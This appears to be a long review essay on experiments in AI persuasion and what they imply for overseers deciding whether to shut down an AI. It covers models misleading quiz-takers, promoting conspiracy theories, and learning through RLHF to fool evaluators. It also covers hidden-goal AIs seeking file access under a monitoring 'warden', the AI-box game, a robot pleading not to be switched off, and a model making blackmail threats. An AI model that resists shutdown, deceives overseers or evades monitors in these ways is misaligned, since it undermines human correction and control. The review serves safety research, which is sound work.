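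*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest attempt to separate these sources. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults had typed conversations, averaging nine minutes, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the control group had no such conversation.

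### More reading or better post-training

The researchers measured a model's scale by the computing power used to train it to predict text. This is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of text, so a higher figure can mean a bigger network, more text or both. To isolate the effect of scale, they gave openly available models the same post-training, using 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, which on this trend makes it 6.8 points more persuasive.

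This is the best evidence for Hinton's explanation, because the models differed only in the training stage he has in mind. But it doesn't show that novels or Machiavelli caused the difference in persuasiveness. A model with more of this training presumably also recalls more facts and keeps better track of a conversation. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained without any persuasive writing, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't attempt that.

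The trend was much weaker among models with their developers' own post-training, at 0.32 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and could have been zero. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, although outside estimates put their training compute at about 5 and 12 times GPT-4o's. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. The two versions were equal in scale and differed only in post-training, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. On the trend across all the models, 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain as much. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they can't say whether the company had rewarded persuasion or something that happened to help with it.

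Earlier research on whether larger models are more persuasive had used single written messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale may help more in conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by 6.9 points with a 200-word message and by 3.6 points more when they could talk to it.

### Training a model to persuade

Persuasion post-training is extra training or adaptation meant specifically to make a model better at changing people's minds. In their preprint of July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two methods. One is imitation, in which they trained models further on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The other is selection, which has four steps:

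1. People discuss political issues with GPT-4o, and the researchers record how far their views change. They collected 56,283 of these conversations.
2. The researchers train a separate copy of GPT-4o, called a reward model, to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it will turn out to be.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn.
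4. The reward model scores the drafts, and the persuadee sees only the one with the highest score.

Imitation had no detectable effect on persuasiveness. Selection added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. It raised the persuasive effect of the smallest model in that experiment, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

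Selection doesn't change the persuading model. The model could already write the better replies, and the reward model picked them out. The reward model was trained to recognize persuasive replies largely on records of how real people's opinions had changed, which is different from learning about persuasion from books such as Machiavelli's.

The benefit of selection depends on how much the drafts differ. If their persuasiveness follows a normal distribution and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 will be 1.87 above, and even the best of 1,000 will be only 3.24 above. Selection helps little when the drafts are similar, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be why it added only 0.6 points, on average, to models that already had their developers' post-training.

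Imitation worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political and social issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Some of the texts came from a small Llama model at different stages of training. The researchers had first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Training it next on persuasive arguments raised the average change in readers' attitudes from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's rating scale, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. A last stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, made no detectable difference.

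The result may differ from the Science study's because the models started from different points. A model just trained to imitate conspiracy websites has a lot of room to improve, while Hackenburg's models could already hold a sensible conversation. The October 2026 result is also weaker evidence. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't register their plan in advance, and their data violated the assumptions of the main analysis. They found that GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other research. But in their follow-up analysis, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the neutral text at every starting attitude they examined, and it is hard to see how both results could be right.

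### Instructions, personal data and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. The models moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 when told to supply facts and evidence. Two other strategies depend on the kind of insight into people that Hinton seemed to have in mind when he mentioned novels. Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's experiences with questions and attentive listening. Both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, at least as these models carried them out.

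Information about the person being persuaded helped only slightly. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and the reasons behind it, and built personal details such as age and party into both kinds of persuasion post-training. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. That interval is narrow enough to show that tailoring helped, which the much smaller GPT-4 debates couldn't establish.

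| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Selection by a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Selection by a reward model, developers' models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personal data | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The methods that worked best also tended to increase the number of checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasive effect. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to supply information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' post-training. This fits the later contest with expert humans, where Hackenburg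 and colleagues found that AI limited to human speed and length only tied with coached debaters.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims accurate. Instructions to supply information cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The newer GPT-4o's share was also 12.5 points below the older version's. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of that system's claims would be inaccurate.

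The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a mild test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Imitation made models' claims 4.9 points more accurate, and the models were no less persuasive.

### Finding out what the target knows and wants

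A persuader who relies on a large number of facts may not need to understand the listener. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game. ("Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for understanding people's behaviour through what they believe and want.) The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target will choose the persuader's proposal after learning two of those four, but will prefer a different one after learning them all. The persuader therefore has to disclose the two helpful facts and withhold the other two.

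The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the revealed condition, but has to ask or guess in the hidden condition. The target in the first experiment was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. The targets in the other two were people who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

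| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was very good at choosing facts once it knew what the target wanted, and very bad at finding that out. A persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

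(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts and falls to 0.6% with twenty. In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game, so its 6% success rate is about what random choice would produce. Human persuaders asked more questions than o3 and disclosed fewer than half as many facts.

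o3 persuaded people much more easily than it persuaded the program, even though it asked people less than one question per game on average in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues calculated that what o3 told the role-players in that condition would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People often volunteered what they wanted, and they may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. The role-players never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so this persuasion didn't harm them. When people acted on their own values, o3 could also try to change those values. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

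These experiments were small. Moore and colleagues had to discard more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit their stated or assigned values. The 94% is 17 successes in 18 games, and o3's lead over people in the hidden condition could be due to chance in both experiments. o3 dates from April 2025. Its failure against the program may reflect weak planning over several steps, which newer models may do better.

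An overseer who applies a fixed rule and volunteers no information is in roughly the program's position. Giving her many facts is a poor way to persuade her, provided the AI doesn't know her rule. But an operator might well write the rule down in a document the AI can read, and an AI that has worked with her for years may have learned what she cares about. Either would put the AI closer to the revealed condition. The small effect of personal data in the Science study is only partly reassuring. On a political question, much the same arguments seem to work on most people, so knowing the individual adds little. But a shutdown decision could depend on one or two facts that matter to a particular overseer.

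### Persuasion nobody asked for

All these models had instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where the models had no such instructions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including a comparison set in which they told the models to persuade. The opening questions came from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. An AI model played the user, and another labelled the techniques in each reply. The researchers compared the results with 372 replies people had written to the same posts.

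All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of the human replies. The most common technique was appealing to logic, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of people's. It is hard to give useful advice without offering a reason, so the overall figure is less alarming than it sounds. People used negative emotions and personal experience more than the models did, and only people used threats. When told to be persuasive, the models used even more logic, and the share of their replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%.

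Much of the text that language models learn to predict is online discussion, so if prediction alone determined how they persuade, they should persuade more like people on Reddit. The models also differed from one another, with Qwen3 offering more encouragement and Claude Sonnet 4 more evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues attribute such differences to training data and post-training. But the audit measured only the models' habits, and didn't test their abilities or their effects on real users. Models can make threats even though none appeared in ordinary advice, since Claude Opus 4 usually made one in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

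### Would a far more capable system persuade differently?

Current models seem to persuade much more by delivering many claims quickly than by Machiavellian insight. Training on human text still matters, because a model can't produce 25 claims about housing policy in a few minutes unless it has learned them somewhere. It is more likely to have learned them from reference works and news reports than from *The Prince*.

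If AI were persuasive only because it makes many claims, people's reading speed would limit how persuasive it could become, and a word limit would help protect overseers. The effect of scale gives no reason to expect the gap between adult and toddler that Hinton describes. On the trend across all models, going from 10.6 points to 50 would take about 25 tenfold increases in computing power. A trend extended that far is unreliable, but the slow rise means that Hinton's stronger claim depends on AI developing a different kind of skill.

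That skill could be choosing the right facts, which o3 did far more often than people did when it could see what its targets knew and wanted. A system that could also find this out for itself might need only a few claims, and a word limit would then offer little protection. Selection by a reward model may be another route. With the open models, it added 2.3 points but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of those points. The reward model had apparently learned to select for something besides the number of claims, and a developer could train such a model on far more conversations.

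Knowing the subject gives an overseer some protection for now. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was 7.0 points when the person being persuaded knew less about the issue and 5.4 when they knew more. We would expect this if AI persuades people largely by giving them information they don't have. The protection may weaken as systems become more capable, because they may have more and more information about their own workings that no engineer can check.

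## Experiments on persuading people against their own interest

Most people in the persuasion experiments gave up nothing by changing their minds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think this makes such results a poor guide to danger. They criticise an earlier set of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Some of those tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. Others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate to charity anyway. They argue that neither kind of test necessarily shows whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

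### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, where human slowness is a severe handicap, but think few real tasks are like that. In many tasks, they say, chance limits what skill can achieve, and trained people are already close to that limit.

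Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction is hard to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Speed raises the same problem. In the contest with expert humans, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The contest fits the prediction if slow typing counts as a minor human weakness, but an overseer would face the AI at full speed unless somebody had slowed it down.

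Even if the prediction is right, it only concerns whether AI is more persuasive than trained people, who can already be hard to resist. Fraudsters, for example, persuade victims to hand over their savings. An AI only as persuasive as an experienced fraudster might still keep itself running if it could work on every overseer at once.

People can act against their own interest because someone has deceived them, as fraud victims do, or because they knowingly accept a loss, such as by giving away money they need. An AI could try to deceive an overseer or persuade them to accept a loss knowingly.

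### Misleading people who are paid to be right

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to test deception. Of the 1,242 Americans recruited, 354 were persuaders and 888 took the quiz. Among the quiz-takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024.

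Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others offered a real answer and an invented one, or asked for a forecast, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader knew which was right, except on the forecasts, where they saw only the recent trend. The quiz-taker knew only that the persuader's input "may or may not be helpful".

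Everyone received £5. The 50 most successful human persuaders and the 50 most accurate quiz-takers who had a persuader each received another £10. The solo group competed for 25 separate bonuses.

| Measure | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader towards the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed the persuader towards the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
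| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than humans when arguing for either the right or the wrong answer, and its lead was larger for the wrong answer. The last row measures the harm better, because people working alone already got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by human deception.

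However, quiz-takers stood to lose very little money. The 50 bonuses of £10 average about 71p for each of the 708 people who had a persuader. Gains in accuracy from good advice also largely offset losses from bad advice. If persuaders argued for the right answer on half the questions and a wrong answer on the other half, average accuracy was 70.2% with a human persuader, the same as working alone, and 68.8% with Claude. Liu and colleagues inferred the effect on earnings from accuracy and did not report it separately.

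Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question. Quiz-takers became less likely to follow Claude towards wrong answers, while their willingness to follow it towards right ones didn't clearly change. Some quiz-takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, while there was no similar drop for human persuaders.

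This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the cheap-talk models. An overseer who catches an AI lying may be harder to deceive later, but that helps little if the first lie is about the only decision that matters.

In a follow-up with 559 people, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered people's accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the kinds of question that appeared in both. DeepSeek was better than the human persuaders at misleading people, but not clearly better at steering them towards right answers.

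Sounding certain may have helped Claude persuade people. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than human persuaders did, and a statistical analysis linked this to part of its advantage. In the policy conversations, AI used fewer emphatic words than people but was still more persuasive. Certainty may matter more in a quiz, where a partner might know the answer. Of the quiz-takers who talked to Claude, 91% recognised it as an AI.

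The quiz is evidence that AI can mislead people who have a reason to be right, and can do it more effectively than people paid to persuade. It isn't a direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human persuaders had no training. The quiz-takers also had no reason to distrust their partner beyond the general warning, and Liu and colleagues point out that people risk little socially by changing their minds about trivia.

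### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Many companies have a financial reason to build persuasive AI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well it would work. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. In their own records, the researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, and they promoted those books in one of five ways. The chatbots ran on five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

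| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

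Choosing at random would give 20%. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot therefore made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade people made a very large one. The chatbot that concealed its intent was about 20 points less persuasive than the one that didn't.

The warning and labels disclosed the chatbot's motive to shoppers, but they reduced its success by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is worrying if we hope that overseers will discount an AI's arguments once they know it has a stake. But a shopper has much less reason than an overseer to act on such a warning, since a sponsored book may still be good.

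To find out how much participants valued the book they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues let them exchange it for $1. Most took the dollar, whether or not a chatbot had promoted their book. Only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored and chose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

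A few people evidently resented being steered, but there is little sign that it left shoppers worse off by their own standards. The chatbot was mostly choosing for people who didn't care much which book they got. The experiment didn't include human booksellers, so it shows how much AI can influence a choice but not whether it does so better than a person.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

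False beliefs can do harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The four experiments had 3,996 participants in total. In the first three, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

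| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was on average about as good at spreading these theories as at refuting them. The experiments had no control conversation, but Costello and colleagues point to earlier work with the same method in which talking about an unrelated subject barely changed people's beliefs. However, large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

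Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, without clearly reducing its success at refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model given this instruction didn't try, and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it did try, it was considerably less persuasive than without the instruction. The Science study had found no benefit from lying, but had tested it only mildly.

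Operators can't count on a system that is resisting shutdown to obey an instruction to be truthful. Training may be more dependable. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, was allowed to invent evidence but usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote, and people's belief in them fell by 14 points. Claude, Grok and Gemini mostly promoted the theories as instructed. The fact-checker rated 41% of Claude's claims for the theories as false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

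Accuracy doesn't remove the danger completely, because a selection of true facts can mislead. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still increased belief by about 11 points. An overseer who checked every statement and found it true could still reach a false conclusion, so she would also need to know what the system had left out.

A second opinion worked much better. After the conversations promoting a theory, participants talked to another copy of the model, which told them it had misled them and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief in the theory by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than at the start. The correction came immediately, so this result supports giving overseers an independent adviser before they decide, rather than at a review a month later.

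People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. That is mildly reassuring about engineers who work with these systems every day, although the study didn't show that using AI makes people resistant.

People can lose something by acting on a belief, even when no money is involved, whereas participants lost nothing by changing their beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude argued for the theory, belief rose by 23 points on the belief scale, but the proportion who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

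People may have been reluctant to embarrass themselves in public. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor, because it would mean AI changes private opinions more easily than actions that could harm the person taking them. But nobody actually posted anything, and Costello and colleagues didn't test why the effects differed.

### What developers have decided to track

The companies that build these models disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for identifying and reducing severe risks from advanced models. The framework uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The level for manipulation, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting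 shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls this level exploratory. To study the risk, its researchers record people's attitudes and randomly assign them to one of three groups, with no AI, explicit steering by a model, or steering that isn't explicit. They then measure attitudes again and observe people's behavior. The company wants to know how well manipulation works and how readily a model engages in it. The second question matters for the rejoinder because nobody is likely to instruct an AI to manipulate its own overseer.

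The latest version of the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, dates from April 2026. It lists manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A separate section covers misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The manipulation level is therefore about people using a model to manipulate other people.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added the category to stay ahead of an emerging danger. Both approaches focus mainly on what people do with AI. Limits on campaigning and investigations of customers would not stop a system from misleading the engineer responsible for it.

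### How far these stakes are from an overseer's

The table ranks the experiments by the most that a persuadee could lose.

| Experiment | Most that giving in could cost | What the researchers compared AI with |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | A false belief, which the researchers then corrected | No other persuader |
| Sponsored books | A better book, when most people preferred $1 to theirs | A search engine |
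| Donations to Save the Children | A £1 bonus | Professional canvassers |
| Quiz | A £10 bonus that about one in 14 received | Paid members of the public |

The £20 bonus in the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised is larger than any of these. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI persuaded people to take real political actions, such as signing petitions and donating money. Signing a petition takes a few seconds and perhaps gives up some privacy, so petitions belong near the bottom of the ranking.

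Only the donation experiment both compared AI with trained human persuaders and asked people to accept a loss they understood. The AI raised more than three times as much as the canvassers. Taken literally, this result is evidence against the prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving to charity is a poor test of self-interest.

An overseer who loses a job paying £40,000 a year loses 2,000 times the £20 in one year, and a dangerous system could kill her. None of the four experiments in the table varied the stake while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether people resist more when they have more to lose. The rejoinder's premise that an overseer will act against her own interest or duty remains largely untested at stakes this high.

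An engineer's own interest may also conflict with her duty to shut down a dangerous AI. She could lose her job for shutting down a profitable service because of a false alarm. If she leaves a dangerous system running, the harm may never come, and if it does, she will share it with everyone else. Waiting would then be safest for her career, and an AI that urged her to wait might need very little skill to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover that case. An operator can make such persuasion harder by guaranteeing that nobody will be punished for a shutdown ordered in good faith.

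## Studies that put people in the overseer's position

Unlike people choosing an e-book or answering a quiz, an overseer has something to guard. Only a few studies come close to putting anyone in that position. The oldest is a role-playing game in which a human plays the AI.

### The AI-box game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, devised a game in 2002 to settle an argument over whether it would be safe to keep a superhuman AI in sealed hardware and talk to it only through text. Some people thought it would be, because the programmers could always refuse to let the AI out. One player is the AI and the other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. They talk in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept the AI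 in.

Those two games had no agreed rules except the minimum time and secrecy, so Yudkowsky wrote some afterwards. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it. The gatekeeper must keep talking and can't consult anyone, but may refuse to give in for any reason or none. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one. Neither player may reveal anything about the game except the outcome.

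Yudkowsky later said he had won both games, and then one of three more for much higher stakes. Among later players, Tuxedage claims one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Another player describes giving in as the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

These games show that one person can sometimes talk another out of a firm resolution when only a little money is at stake. But they can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky played only people who favoured boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it, and because players decide whether to report their games. Even if he had picked his opponents at random, three wins in five would be consistent with any success rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

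He keeps the transcripts secret because he thinks readers would tell themselves they would have resisted that particular argument. He may be right, but secrecy also hides why a gatekeeper gave in. If someone opened the box out of curiosity, or to help publicise the danger of AI, we learn nothing from the result about how an engineer guarding a real system would act. A trusted outsider could read the logs and report the gatekeeper's reason.

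Some people who follow the game argue that if a human can win under these rules, a superhuman AI should find it easier. A real AI could offer real bribes, and it could win by trickery as well as by argument. But a real gatekeeper could also walk away, phone a colleague or test a cancer cure the AI offered. The gatekeepers in the game knew that typing the words would not release a real AI.

### A language model that wants access

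Nobody seems to have published a controlled version of the game with a language model as the prisoner. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In that study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI system's help, and in two of them, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a coding assistant helping to set up a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the person's home folder. In the other three, the AI tried to steer the person towards the weaker of two job candidates, a risky business strategy, or an investment fund with a high fee.

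The AI succeeded in 65.4% of these conversations. Some people might have made the same choice anyway, and no group decided without an AI, so this figure isn't a persuasive effect in the sense used earlier. Wachowiak and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants a second AI, the warden, which read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation but couldn't block anything. With the warden, the first AI's success rate fell to 30.4%. The drop was 39 percentage points in the file-access scenario and 19 in the hiring scenario, where the difference could be due to chance.

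The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it monitored. This is encouraging because an operator who distrusts its most capable system may have only weaker ones to monitor it. The warden also raised false alarms. When the monitored AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision. Some of the caution was sensible, though, because people who hesitated to share a whole folder with an honest assistant usually offered it the specific files it needed.

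This is evidence about whether people would refuse to give an AI power more than about whether they would switch one off. The participants also weren't much like gatekeepers, because they didn't know they had anything to guard. Wachowiak and colleagues included honest assistants partly to keep them from suspecting it. A more capable system might also learn to write messages that reassured the warden.

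### A robot that asked people not to switch it off

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave people the chance to switch off a robot. They left each of 85 people, nearly all students in Germany, alone with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each person spent about ten minutes planning a week with it and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot replied, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

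Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42. Among those who switched it off, people who had heard the plea took an average of 10.0 seconds to try, and the others took 4.7.

Friendliness mattered less than the researchers expected. The robot told some participants jokes and stories about itself and spoke to others like a machine, but this made no significant difference to how many left it on. People hesitated longest, for 14 seconds on average, when a robot that had spoken like a machine pleaded with them. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot.

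Some participants said they left the robot on because they felt sorry for it, or because it said it didn't want to be switched off. Others said they had a free choice, wanted to see what it would do next or were afraid of doing something wrong. The second group's reasons would matter little to an engineer who knew the procedure and had orders to follow it. Horstmann and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which researchers gave people instructions instead of a choice. In one, every participant gave a robot what they believed was the strongest available electric shock, though many felt uncomfortable. In the other, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer.

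A two-sentence plea can stop some people from switching off a robot when they have no reason to switch it off. The study does not seem to have been directly replicated, and 70% of those who heard the plea switched the robot off anyway. But the plea took no skill at argument and gave no reason why leaving the robot on would benefit anyone other than the robot.

### Approving work that is wrong

Overseers will probably spend far more time judging an AI's work than listening to it plead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens to that judgement when developers train a model to win human approval. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards answers people rate highly.) They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, using automatic stand-ins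 for human judges to set the rewards. One stand-in imitated people's verdicts on answers to similar questions, and another imitated the preferences of users of a public chatbot-comparison site. For programs, the stand-in checked only whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because human evaluators had tended to write a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and ten programming students judged answers from the models before and after this training. The models hardly got better at the tasks, but the evaluators were worse at judging the answers given after training.

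| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Each story question had two possible answers, so an evaluator guessing at random would have been wrong half the time. In the first row, evaluators did worse than that after the model's training. They had the story in front of them and earned twice as much for a correct verdict, but they had only three minutes to check a text that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes each. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but still made more mistakes.

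The trained models invented statistics, quoted the story selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they gave a newer model and the judge the full story, using the general-preference reward, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories with the newer model, it learned little, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy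 didn't return.

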